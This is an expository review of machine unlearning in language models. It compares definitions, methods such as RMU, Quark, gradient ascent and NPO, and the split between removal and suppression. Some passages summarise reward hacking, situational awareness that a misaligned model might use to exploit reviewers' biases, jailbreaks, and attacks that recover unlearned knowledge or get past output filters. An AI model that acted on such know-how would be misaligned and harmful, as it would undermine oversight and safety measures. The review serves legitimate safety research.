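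SimNPO is a fine-tuning method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. With this method, the searched forget sets removed only about 21% of the extractable passages in the target works, and slightly more, 23% to 26%, from works that unlearning was supposed to leave intact. Using the test passages as the forget set removed 99.4% from the target works, but it also removed 86.3% from the other works and lowered scores on six general tests by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

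These figures changed a great deal with a different training method, UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions with the scores of selected tokens lowered. On the three models that Jha and colleagues used to compare methods, one searched forget set gave a 10.5% reduction with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL. UNDIAL did little harm to the models' general abilities when it used the test passages, but it still removed about 84% of the extractable passages from the works the models were meant to retain.

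Jha and colleagues hypothesize that this damage happens because songs and books share so much text in the training data. They may be right, but their results would also fit another explanation. Training a model on thousands of short passages that it must not continue may make it worse at reciting any text.

The benchmark causes trouble for both definitions. The narrow one requires a list of documents, and a songwriter can't be expected to know about the sandwich review. Under the broad one she can just name the song, but the developer then has to choose what to train on. On the same three models with SimNPO, replacing that searched forget set with the test passages raised the result from 10.5% to 100%. Two developers could therefore receive the same request, use the same method and produce very different models.

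### Hazardous capabilities and a random direction

When the target is a capability, there is no original text to search for. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Their task was to unlearn "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". Later surveys use their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), as a standard example.

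RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way from prompt to answer. At each layer, every token in the text has its own list of these numbers, called a vector. The developer picks one layer and draws a random vector u, which stays fixed throughout. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the loss on the forget set as

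$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\ \frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert H_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\rVert^2$$

where H<sub>θ</sub>(t) is the activation vector for token t at the chosen layer, L<sub>x</sub> is the number of tokens in the text x, and c sets how long the random vector should be. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\ \frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert H_\theta(t)-H_{\text{orig}}(t)\big\rVert^2$$

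Training minimises the first loss plus a multiple of the second.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, training moves activations toward the point (6, 8). Suppose a token in a virology paper has the activation (1, −2). Its squared distance from that point is 5² + 10² = 125. After some training, the activation might be (5, 7), which reduces the squared distance to 2. Training also moves the activations for "virus" and "protein" in that paper toward (6, 8), so the later layers get little information that distinguishes them.

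Only the documents in F specify the capability to be forgotten. The two formulas and the random vector contain no information about viruses, weapons or hacking. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues used papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, that had served as sources for their test questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub. They did not need to know whether a model had trained on any of these documents, and they presented the method's ability to work without all the relevant training data as an advantage.

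For this target, it is not obvious what retrained model an unlearned model should be compared with. Removing the PubMed papers from the training data would leave textbooks, lectures and forum posts that cover the same material, and a capable model might use harmless facts to infer some of what those sources leave out.

One version of the paper that introduced RMU calls the method CUT and uses a meaningful direction. The researchers told the model in one prompt that it was a novice at, for example, "bioterrorism", and in another that it was an expert. They subtracted the expert's activations from the novice's and pushed the model's activations along the difference. RMU uses a random vector instead, so it can reduce a capability without any description of what lacking it would be like.

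After unlearning with CUT, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Its average score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep.

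Li, Pan and colleagues collected harmless virology texts for the retain set but got better results with general Wikipedia articles, because texts closely related to the hazardous material tended to teach it to the model again. They didn't attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU is imprecise because it disturbs activations without regard to what they represent. Harmful and harmless knowledge can share the same activations, so the method may damage both. Jha and colleagues' results with RMU on songs and books are consistent with this. When they used searched forget sets, RMU removed about a third of the extractable target passages and lowered general test scores by an average of 12.7 to 20.5 percentage points.

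### What "forget Paris" and "forget Stephen King" cover

The main objection to the broad view is that its requests are underspecified. In the earlier example, the request is to forget that Paris is the capital of France. But the model has also learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in the French capital. If the model keeps both facts, anyone can recover the answer by asking two questions. Unlearning has to remove at least one of them, and the request doesn't specify which.

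One reply is to write rules of entailment. The developer lists the statements that follow from the target, along with the groups of statements that together imply it, and ensures that the model loses enough of them. Liu and colleagues accept that setting the scope involves working out when facts imply one another, which they describe as difficult. Feng and colleagues' category for relations is a sensible starting point. For example, the model should lose the link between Paris and "capital of France" but keep what else it knows about the city and the country. Tests should cover the link in both directions and through intermediate steps such as the Eiffel Tower.

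This helps a good deal with facts that have a simple form, but a rule still can't determine which of the two Eiffel Tower facts to remove. Somebody could reasonably prefer to remove the statement about the capital, since the model would lose less, but that preference is about what the model should keep and doesn't follow from logic.

Entailment also doesn't cover strong hints. The fact that the French parliament meets in Paris doesn't imply that Paris is the capital, because the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague and the Dutch capital is Amsterdam. Most people would still guess correctly from that fact. If the scope includes every fact that makes the answer likely, the model may have to forget much of French political history, but if it includes only strict implications, the model can still guess the answer.

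Yoon and colleagues' example, "Forget Stephen King", is worse because it doesn't state a fact. Feng and colleagues would treat it as a composite request and split it into parts. The text of the novels is a set of instances, King's life story is an identity, his authorship of each book is a relation, and his manner of writing is a style. Each part then gets its own prompts, test for whether the target is present, and list of things to preserve. The developer can report the worst result or a weighted average.

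Splitting the request into parts makes it possible to test, and makes the requester notice that she may want only some of the parts forgotten. She still has to decide which ones. For example, a film adaptation is also part of its director's career, which the model should presumably still know about.

The reason for a request can sometimes settle such questions. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues observe that copyright protects the wording of a work but not the facts in it, whereas disclosing personal information harms privacy however the model phrases it. Plot summaries can therefore stay if King's publisher makes the request, but if a private individual asks for her medical history to be forgotten, a paraphrase is as bad as a quotation. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) builds a benchmark on this principle, guided by American copyright law. Its scope includes requests to revise or extend a protected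 book, because the law reserves derivative works to the copyright owner, but excludes criticism and commentary, which the law allows as fair use.

The other reply is to define the scope with hard test cases instead of rules. Liu, He and colleagues did this for deprecated functions. One set of tests checks that the model avoids the old function in code it hasn't trained on, and another checks that it still uses unrelated functions as before. CleanSlate's retained songs and factual questions serve the same purpose. Test cases are easier to agree on than rules, and they catch failures such as the one with Russian questions about Harry Potter. But they settle the scope only for the prompts somebody thought to test. A developer whose model passes them all still knows little about how it handles other prompts, especially when the target is as broad as "Stephen King".

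Yoon and colleagues could fairly answer that this confirms their complaint, since each scope is still somebody's decision about what the model should say. That is true, but the strict definition also depends on a decision. It gives a clear result only after somebody has chosen F, as someone must for the publisher who wants the plot of a novel removed. The strict view is stronger when F is given from the start, as it is when a patient withdraws her records.

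For hazardous capabilities, specialists decide what a model should forget. Li, Pan and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general biology, which should be kept; expert virology, such as methods for reconstructing viruses; and instructions for a bioweapon, which should be removed. They chose the middle level as the material to remove because publishing questions about the most dangerous level would itself be a risk. They mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures, but researchers who develop treatments may still need some of the middle level. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

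## The view that the target is unwanted behaviour

Developers sometimes care more about changing how a model behaves than about what information it holds. They may want it to stop producing insults, associating certain jobs with one sex or making up facts. On the behavioural view, such behaviour is itself a proper target for unlearning. Unlearning succeeds if the behaviour stops and the model otherwise answers as it did before.

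The word "unlearning" seems natural here because pretraining teaches models to imitate text from the web, including toxic text. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quark* that unwanted behaviours are too varied for developers to avoid them all, or even specify them in advance, so developers need ways to remove them afterwards. One way is to fine-tune the model on well-behaved text, but such text is hard to collect, and the model may overfit to it and lose other abilities. Another is to use a program that detects the bad behaviour, but a detector gives a finished passage a single score, which doesn't show what next-token probabilities to change.

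### Quark's training loop

Quark turns the detector's scores into labels that a model can learn to follow. In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues used it to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic. Their detector was Google's Perspective API, which scored each text from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic). The loop has four steps:

1. GPT-2 continues each of 85,000 prompts, and the detector scores the results. The prompts, continuations and scores go into a pool.
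2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups. Each group gets a label called a reward token, from r<sub>1</sub> for the most toxic text to r<sub>5</sub> for the least.
3. The model trains on text from all five groups, with the group's reward token in front of each prompt.
4. The model continues the prompts again, now always with r<sub>5</sub> in front. The detector scores the new continuations, they join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

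The training objective in step 3 is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a continuation from group k, p<sub>0</sub> is the original model and p<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training. The first term makes the model more likely to generate y after r<sub>k</sub>. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β, set to 0.05, controls the weight of this penalty.

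The groups are relative, so a mildly rude continuation might start in the r<sub>5</sub> group and drop to r<sub>3</sub> once the pool contains more polite text. As a result, r<sub>5</sub> comes to stand for less and less toxic writing. After training, the developer puts r<sub>5</sub> in front of every prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 10,000 new prompts, with 25 continuations for each. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, compared with 3.5% for the Quark model and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. These figures may overstate how well Quark and PPO work, because the same detector was used to train the models and to score their output. Human raters compared pairs of texts and found Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

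When Lu and colleagues trained on the least toxic group alone, toxicity fell further, but the writing became much less fluent and varied. The better version therefore trains on toxic text too, and r<sub>1</sub> still produces more toxic writing than r<sub>5</sub>. They suggest that a developer could delete the low-reward tokens before releasing the model, but concede that this wouldn't fully solve the problem.

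### Unlearning from bad examples alone

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) offered unlearning as a cheap alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model on human preferences. In RLHF, developers fine-tune the model on good answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Developers often have to pay people to write the good answers. Bad answers are cheaper to collect because users report them and testers can provoke them.

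Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with little money should first stop the model from giving bad answers, since one awful reply can lose a user's trust even after hundreds of good ones. In a footnote, they exclude Quark as work "claiming to do unlearning" that still needs positive examples.

Their method makes three adjustments to the weights θ at each step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{fgt}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{rdn}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

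Each adjustment reduces one loss, and its ε value sets the size of the adjustment. L<sub>fgt</sub>, the gradient ascent term, is the model's error on the harmful answers with the sign reversed. L<sub>rdn</sub> is the error on irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts, such as a sentence about European languages in response to a request for insults. L<sub>nor</sub> measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions have drifted from the original model's.

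Yao and colleagues used a forget set of harmful questions and answers that need not have been in the training data. They wanted the model's outputs to differ as much as possible from those answers, including on similar prompts outside the forget set. They state that they were not trying to match a retrained model.

After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the model's error on the harmful answers was already very high, but it still gave harmful replies, presumably because making one such answer unlikely leaves many others possible. After about 1,000 batches, it replied to harmful prompts with blank space.

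They compared the method with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The last column of the table gives the share of distinct tokens in the replies to new harmful prompts, so a low figure means heavy repetition.

| Training | Harmful replies, prompts in the forget set | Harmful replies, new prompts | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
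| Gradient ascent, no irrelevant answers | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with irrelevant answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 |

Unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF, but the claim of "better alignment performance" needs qualifying. Each percentage comes from 200 prompts, so 3% and 7.5% represent 6 and 15 harmful replies. The model with the lowest rates mostly produced blanks or nonsense. The version that wrote readable text did about as well as RLHF, but its replies had nothing to do with the question. Yao and colleagues accept this because a model never trained on good answers can't be expected to give them.

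Yao and colleagues also tried to unlearn hallucination, or stating false things as fact. The forget set held wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions, while the ordinary questions were straightforward. Gradient ascent cut the rate of hallucinated answers to new misleading questions from 60% to 9%, again by making the model repeat itself uselessly. They explain that the model only had to learn which kind of question not to answer. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the model would invent fewer facts when asked a straightforward question.

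### How surveys widened the list

Liu and colleagues divide the uses of unlearning into two areas: copyright and privacy, and "sociotechnical harm reduction", which covers toxic and illegal outputs, hallucination, bias and attacks on the model. The attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and hidden triggers planted in the training data. Yao, Xu and Liu are also among the survey's authors, and it repeats their argument that unlearning takes fewer resources than RLHF. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) gives the same reasons.

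Other surveys were more cautious about the early work. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list Quark among unlearning methods based on RLHF, but warn that the model's parameters may still hold sensitive information afterwards. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* calls unlearning a technique for "negative alignment", meaning that it prevents undesirable outputs, while RLHF steers the model towards helpful ones. On this account a developer would use both, whereas Yao and colleagues wanted an alternative for when RLHF was too expensive. The survey discusses alignment only as a related topic and still defines unlearning in terms of a subset of the training data.

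*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes behaviour in its definition of unlearning. A developer supplies an "unlearning corpus" of examples, and the updated system should "no longer exhibit or retain any knowledge or behaviors" that the corpus demonstrates. Its performance on unrelated tasks should stay the same.

Their list of possible applications goes well beyond rudeness:

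- Defence against jailbreaks, perhaps by making the model forget features that it associates with adversarial prompts.
- Reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole in its reward. Models trained on human preferences may write needlessly long answers, for instance, because the people who compared answers tended to choose longer ones.
- Value alignment, meaning the correction of behaviour that conflicts with what people want.
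- Situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own training and deployment. A model with goals unlike its developers' could use such knowledge to play on the known biases of human reviewers. Removing it might prevent this, or let developers see how the model behaves without it.

These targets are less alike than grouping them together implies. Situational awareness is a body of knowledge, listed because of what a model might do with it. For reward hacking, Barez and colleagues mention remedies such as stopping training early and designing better rewards, which few people would call unlearning.

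Barez and colleagues are sceptical about using unlearning for value alignment. They argue that alignment emerges from a model's broader knowledge and capabilities, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably correct it. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because there the developer can identify the data to remove.

### Forgetting as a tool

In their March 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues also include cases where nobody objects to the target. They group privacy, copyright and harmful content under "safety forgetting", and add "functional forgetting", which means using unlearning to study or improve a model. They describe three such uses.

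Behaviour probing tests whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer is related to how it reached that answer. Tutek and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning into steps, train the model to be less able to produce one of them, and ask the question again. A changed answer suggests that the step mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have written the step only to justify an answer it had already reached.

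"Graceful forgetting" removes old knowledge that interferes with new learning. Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a set of prompts, then scored each answer by how much suppressing it should help the model learn the new task. During training, they alternated between teaching the model the task and making it unlearn the highest-scoring answers.

The remaining use is regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a small case study of their own, in which they used standard unlearning methods on several families of models to target NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems. Average scores rose consistently only for the Qwen2.5 models, and the others got noticeably worse. Earlier work had found that a Qwen2.5 model could solve mathematics problems with parts of the question missing, which suggests that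 it had memorised them. Xu and colleagues infer that unlearning may help a model that has specialised too far and harm one that hasn't, but they say this needs further validation.

The survey still defines unlearning as approximating a model trained without specified data. Behaviour probing doesn't fit that definition well. The text to forget is a sentence the model has just written, so no developer could retrain the model without it.

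### Who decides what counts as bad behaviour

The main objection to the behavioural view is that its target is a policy choice that corresponds to no part of the training data. Yoon and colleagues raise this objection about rules on explosives, and Quark's experiments illustrate it. Lu and colleagues used the same loop to unlearn negative sentiment and, separately, positive sentiment. When they unlearned positive sentiment, the share of positive continuations to positive prompts fell from 99% to 27.5%. Positive sentiment became a fault because the experimenters reversed the reward, not because of anything in GPT-2's training data.

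Even toxicity as a target depended on someone's decision about what counts as toxic. Lu and colleagues targeted whatever Google's Perspective API scored as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" between January and May 2022, and they warn that their model inherits the API's social biases. If Google had later changed the API, the target would have changed even though GPT-2's training data had not.

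Some behaviours also have no obvious source in particular documents. Lu and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-2 to repeat itself less. Repetition is most common when a program always picks the most probable next token, so it depends partly on how the program generates text. A developer couldn't expect to fix it by deleting repetitive web pages. Similarly, the long-winded answers that come from reward hacking arise in preference training.

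*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes unlearning as the removal of "specific information or behaviors", so that the model acts as if it had never seen the underlying data. This assumes that a behaviour has underlying data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, try to make that assumption precise. Let F<sub>full</sub> be all the training examples that show a behaviour, and F a representative sample of them. An unlearning method 𝒰 should then satisfy

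$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),F,D)\approx\mathcal{A}(D\setminus F_{\text{full}})$$

where 𝒜 is the training procedure, D is the training data and ≈ means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable. They call the older goal of matching a model retrained without F alone "untraining".

The two goals can require very different changes to the model. Suppose the training data contains a million insulting posts and F holds 100 of them. Retraining without those 100 would hardly change the model, so untraining should hardly change it either. Unlearning should produce a model like one trained without any of the million posts.

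Unlearning an unwanted behaviour requires a method to generalise from a sample of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on corrupted training data in which methods that did well with the full list of bad examples failed badly with only part of it. They also cite more encouraging evidence from harmful requests, where a model that unlearned the steps for theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb.

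In principle, the definition by Triantafillou and colleagues gives the behavioural view a retrained reference model. But someone has to decide which posts are insulting, and a stricter judge would produce a larger F<sub>full</sub> and a different reference model. They acknowledge that a sample doesn't determine the behaviour uniquely and that developers may be unable to find every example. They also limit the definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined subset of the data makes sense, which probably excludes repetition.

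A more practical reply is that developers need policies anyway, because a company has to decide what its product may say. These rules may change often, and Yao and colleagues list changing community policies among the reasons for unlearning. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise their targets several times as they discover new forms of harm, much as reinforcement learning researchers revise a reward when a system exploits it. Developers can revise a policy in this way, and they can test compliance by running prompts through the model, without the original training data or a retrained reference model.

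The reliability of such a test depends on its prompts and its judge. Yao and colleagues measured harm with a moderation model trained on the same dataset as their forget set. Lu and colleagues' automatic test of Quark had a similar weakness, but they also used human raters and story-writing prompts unlike those in training. On the story prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 61% to 1.8%. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, which may be enough for a company worried about insults.

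Yoon and colleagues want to keep plain "unlearning" for data deletion, but they would accept "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise if researchers used it consistently and said what evidence would support the claim. Triantafillou and colleagues also complain that the word covers too much, but they would keep "unlearning" for concepts and behaviours and give the deletion of particular data a new name.

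## The view that removal and suppression are two different goals

Yoon et al. and Triantafillou et al. disagree about which projects should be called "unlearning". Other researchers start from the developer's goal, which may be to take information out of the model (removal) or only to keep it out of the answers (suppression). Two works organise the field around this distinction, but they define the boundary differently.

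### Sorting methods by intention

In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for grouping methods by technique and overlooking what each was for. They call a method removal-intended if it is meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set, or the trace left by training on it. A suppression-intended method is meant to make the model behave as if it lacked the knowledge, though the model may still hold it. Data protection law may require removal, while a company that wants to block harmful answers may need only suppression.

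Removal-intended methods have to change the weights, where the influence of the data lies. Suppression can happen anywhere between the prompt and the answer, so it has more branches:

| Intention | Branch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Gradient ascent and its variants | Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent |
| Removal | Model editing | Task arithmetic, which reverses the effect of extra training on the forget set |
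| Suppression | Fine-tuning all the weights | Inverted hinge loss, which promotes the runner-up to the original answer |
| Suppression | Prompt | A retrieval system that spots material from the forget set and adds an instruction to keep it confidential |
| Suppression | Internal activations | RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector |
| Suppression | Output scores | Subtracting the scores of an assistant model that has memorised the forget set |

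NPO addresses a weakness of gradient ascent, whose error on the forget set can grow without limit, so that training goes on damaging the model. NPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here r is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y to the prompt x, divided by the same probability in the original model, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO's gradient for this answer is 2r<sup>β</sup>/(1 + r<sup>β</sup>) times gradient ascent's. At the start r is 1, so the two gradients are equal. With β = 1, NPO's gradient is about 2% of gradient ascent's once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was in the original model.

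In task arithmetic, the developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set, records how much each weight changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. If training on a novel raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting the full change from the original gives 0.47.

The inverted hinge loss for one token is 1 plus the probability of the original token, minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose the model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.9 and the most likely alternative 0.05, for a loss of 1.85. If training changes these to 0.1 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.5, and the model can still answer fluently by using the alternative. Gradient ascent also lowers the probability of the original token, but it doesn't train the model toward a particular replacement.

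### Sorting information by where it sits

Bogen and colleagues begin with the information itself, and define three kinds that somebody might want a model to unlearn:

- Observed information is data that the developer explicitly presented to the model in training. Their example is the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". The target could be the whole sentence, the digits alone, or every training example that mentions Susan.
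- Latent information was not in the training data, but somebody can derive it from patterns that the model learned. If one document says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This need not be true, since Carlos might attend by video.
- Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of the other two, such as a model's representation of Marie Curie, basketball, justice or Cubism, or its ability to reason mathematically.

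They admit that no clear line separates complicated latent information from a concept. The line between observed and latent information matters more, because it limits what removal can do. A developer can search a dataset for Susan's number, delete it and train a new model, but she can't do the same for Carlos's whereabouts, because no document states them. A model could only infer them by combining two documents. Deleting either one would prevent the inference, but the developer would first have to notice that the two combine, and Susan may never have asked anyone to delete her address.

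Suppression methods can target all three kinds. A filter can block a memorised phone number, and fine-tuning can make a model less likely to discuss a concept that appears in millions of documents. Bogen and colleagues add that these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are closer to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want.

### Five mismatches between goals and methods

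From these definitions, Bogen and colleagues derive five ways in which a method can fail to deliver what somebody wanted from it.

Their first point is that suppressing an output doesn't replace removing training data. Suppose the developer leaves Susan's number in the training data and adds a filter that blocks it. The weights may still hold the number, and an unusual prompt, such as one asking for the digits as words, might get it past the filter. The filter doesn't satisfy a law that requires the developer to take the record out of the training data. It may satisfy a law that only requires that ordinary users don't see the number, even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

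Removing training data doesn't guarantee that the output will stop, either. Suppose the developer deletes every copy of Susan's phone number and retrains the model. The new model has still seen other phone numbers and can produce digits in the same format, so it could produce hers. The chance that seven random digits match her number is one in ten million. The chance of a match would be much higher for something that follows a pattern, such as a work email address made from her name and her employer's. Similarly, an image model trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse can still draw something very like him.

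The developer could try to prevent this by deleting more, but it is hard to know how much is enough. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, she could remove everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would lose far more than anyone asked for. A smaller deletion might leave enough for the model to draw him anyway.

A third mismatch arises because researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting a model and checking its answers, but a model is not equivalent to its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without Alice's records, and the remaining data describe many people who resemble her. A user enters Alice's age and address, which may be public, and asks about her health. The model combines these details with what it learned about the others and reveals her condition. A wrong guess might also violate her privacy.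 So neither a revealing answer nor a harmless one shows whether her records influenced the model.

The other two mismatches concern consequences. Controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them. For example, someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might need only an explanation of one innocuous reaction to make it. Removal and suppression can also both affect things nobody targeted, such as when deleting some facts changes a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones.

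### Where the two schemes cross

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent as removal because its designers wanted to reverse the effect of training, but Bogen and colleagues classify it, along with NPO, as output suppression because the model was trained on the data and nobody can guarantee that the data's influence is gone. They define removal as retraining without the data, a procedure that gives the same guarantee with less compute, or an approximation that comes with a proof.

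*SoK*'s removal branches include a method that meets this standard, Kuo and colleagues' exact deletion of one user's fine-tuning data. But the table lists it under task arithmetic, beside methods with no such guarantee. The table omits full retraining because Ren and colleagues treat it as the ideal that other methods are meant to approximate. The two schemes are much more similar on suppression, which in both includes changes to the prompt and to the finished output.

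The two schemes disagree because they use different criteria. Ren and colleagues sort by what the designer hoped to do to the model, while Bogen and colleagues consider where the information is, whether a method can reach it there, and how sure anyone can be of the result.

### What a reader can learn from an intention label

Ren and colleagues themselves doubt that methods intended to remove knowledge remove much of it. They know of no theory that guarantees removal, and they cite several experiments in which the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model unlearned by gradient ascent answered a full question wrongly but could answer correctly when given only part of it. Yuan and colleagues recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding optimised strings to the prompts. Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model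 on independent facts.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Chen and colleagues showed that one powerful attack, which adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, can make a model produce text that wasn't in its training data, so the attack's success is weak evidence that a model retained the text. Deeb and Roger's result is harder to dismiss, because their fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers.

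In earlier work, Ren and other researchers looked for an explanation by comparing the model's activations on questions about invented authors that it had unlearned, questions it was meant to keep, and questions it had never seen. If gradient ascent had removed the knowledge, the activations for the unlearned questions should resemble those for the never-seen ones. But the kept and never-seen questions stayed close together while the unlearned ones formed a separate cluster, so the model still distinguished them from the others. Thaker and colleagues found that putting an unlearned question next to an ordinary one made a model fail at the ordinary one too.

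Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent turns the forget set into a signal. The loss rewards larger errors when the prompt contains text from the forget set, so the model learns to answer such prompts badly, which is suppression regardless of the designer's intent.

The labels also don't reliably show what the designers intended. *SoK* lists Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method as suppression-intended because it trains on substitute answers, although they set out to imitate a model that had never seen the books. It lists Yao, Xu and Liu's gradient ascent as removal-intended, although they wanted different outputs and said they were not trying to match a retrained model. NPO and the inverted hinge loss both fine-tune a model to make the original answer less likely, but they have opposite labels. The labels fit technique better than intent, since they mostly separate methods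 that reverse the training loss or the training itself from other methods.

Other researchers use the words differently. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls the fine-tuning method of Jang and colleagues (2022) "suppression-based", while *SoK* cites the same work as an example of removal-intended gradient ascent. A developer may also intend removal but use a method that can't achieve it. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Ren and colleagues point out that this can't truly erase what the original weights hold, even with a removal-intended loss.

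One alternative is to sort methods by outcome, which is closer to what a person who asked for deletion would want to know. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* uses three levels. At the lowest, the model stops giving the information in response to ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. At the highest, neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain information attributable to the removed data. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

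The best defence of intention labels is that outcomes are hard to establish. A method at the highest level today could drop to the lowest next month if somebody invents a better attack, but its purpose would stay the same. The purpose also determines what counts as failure. If the information is still in the weights, a removal-intended method has failed, but a suppression-intended one may have done all it was meant to do. On this defence, Ren and colleagues' evidence against gradient ascent shows why the label is useful, since nobody could call the method a failed attempt at removal without knowing that removal was the aim.

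I find this persuasive only for labels that come from the designers' own stated goals.

 A survey that infers the goal from the loss function can't hold designers to a promise they never made.

### Sorting by stage instead

In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues sort methods by when the developer intervenes, and reject sorting them by objective or intention. The three stages are during training, after training, and while people are using the model. SISA, which splits the data into shards in advance, belongs to the first stage, while filters and special prompts belong to the last.

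They argue that this separates how to change the weights from which weights to change, two decisions that other schemes combine. In their example, RMU, the designers chose a loss and also found that they could compute it at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. A developer who treats these as separate choices can combine RMU's loss with another method's way of choosing weights.

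Stage is also easy to check. A customer who can't change the weights can rule out the first two stages without knowing anybody's intentions. For the question of removal, though, the scheme helps mainly at the two ends. Training-time methods ensure that the final model never trained on the deleted data, and methods that act during use leave the weights as they were. Most of the disputed methods fall in between:

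| Method | *SoK* | Yoon and colleagues | *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Removal-intended | Likelihood suppression | After training |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | Suppression-intended | Knowledge editing | After training |
| RMU | Suppression-intended | Representation obfuscation | After training |
| Mislabelled examples in the prompt | Suppression-intended | Inference-time intervention | During use |

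*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) proposes a way to unify erasure and refusal. It divides existing methods into those that delete knowledge by changing the weights and those that detect a forbidden question and refuse it, usually without changing the weights.

### Whether not answering is enough

Many developers may not need removal. If the danger is that users will see private data, copyrighted passages or unsafe instructions, a system that reliably withholds them prevents that. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the target under expected conditions of use. Bogen and colleagues also suspect that suppression is often what the interested parties really care about.

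This distinction has some legal precedent. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how Google should handle requests to be forgotten. As Bogen and colleagues describe the ruling, Google had to keep the information out of search results visible in the relevant countries, but didn't necessarily have to delete it from the underlying storage.

Current practice also supports this view. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarised a July 2025 meeting between academic experts and data protection regulators. The experts agreed that most developers were using suppression filters and were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning. This shows what developers found practical, which may differ from what they owed to the people whose data they used. One expert objected that users can get around filters, and that people should care about what a model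 stores regardless of what it usually outputs.

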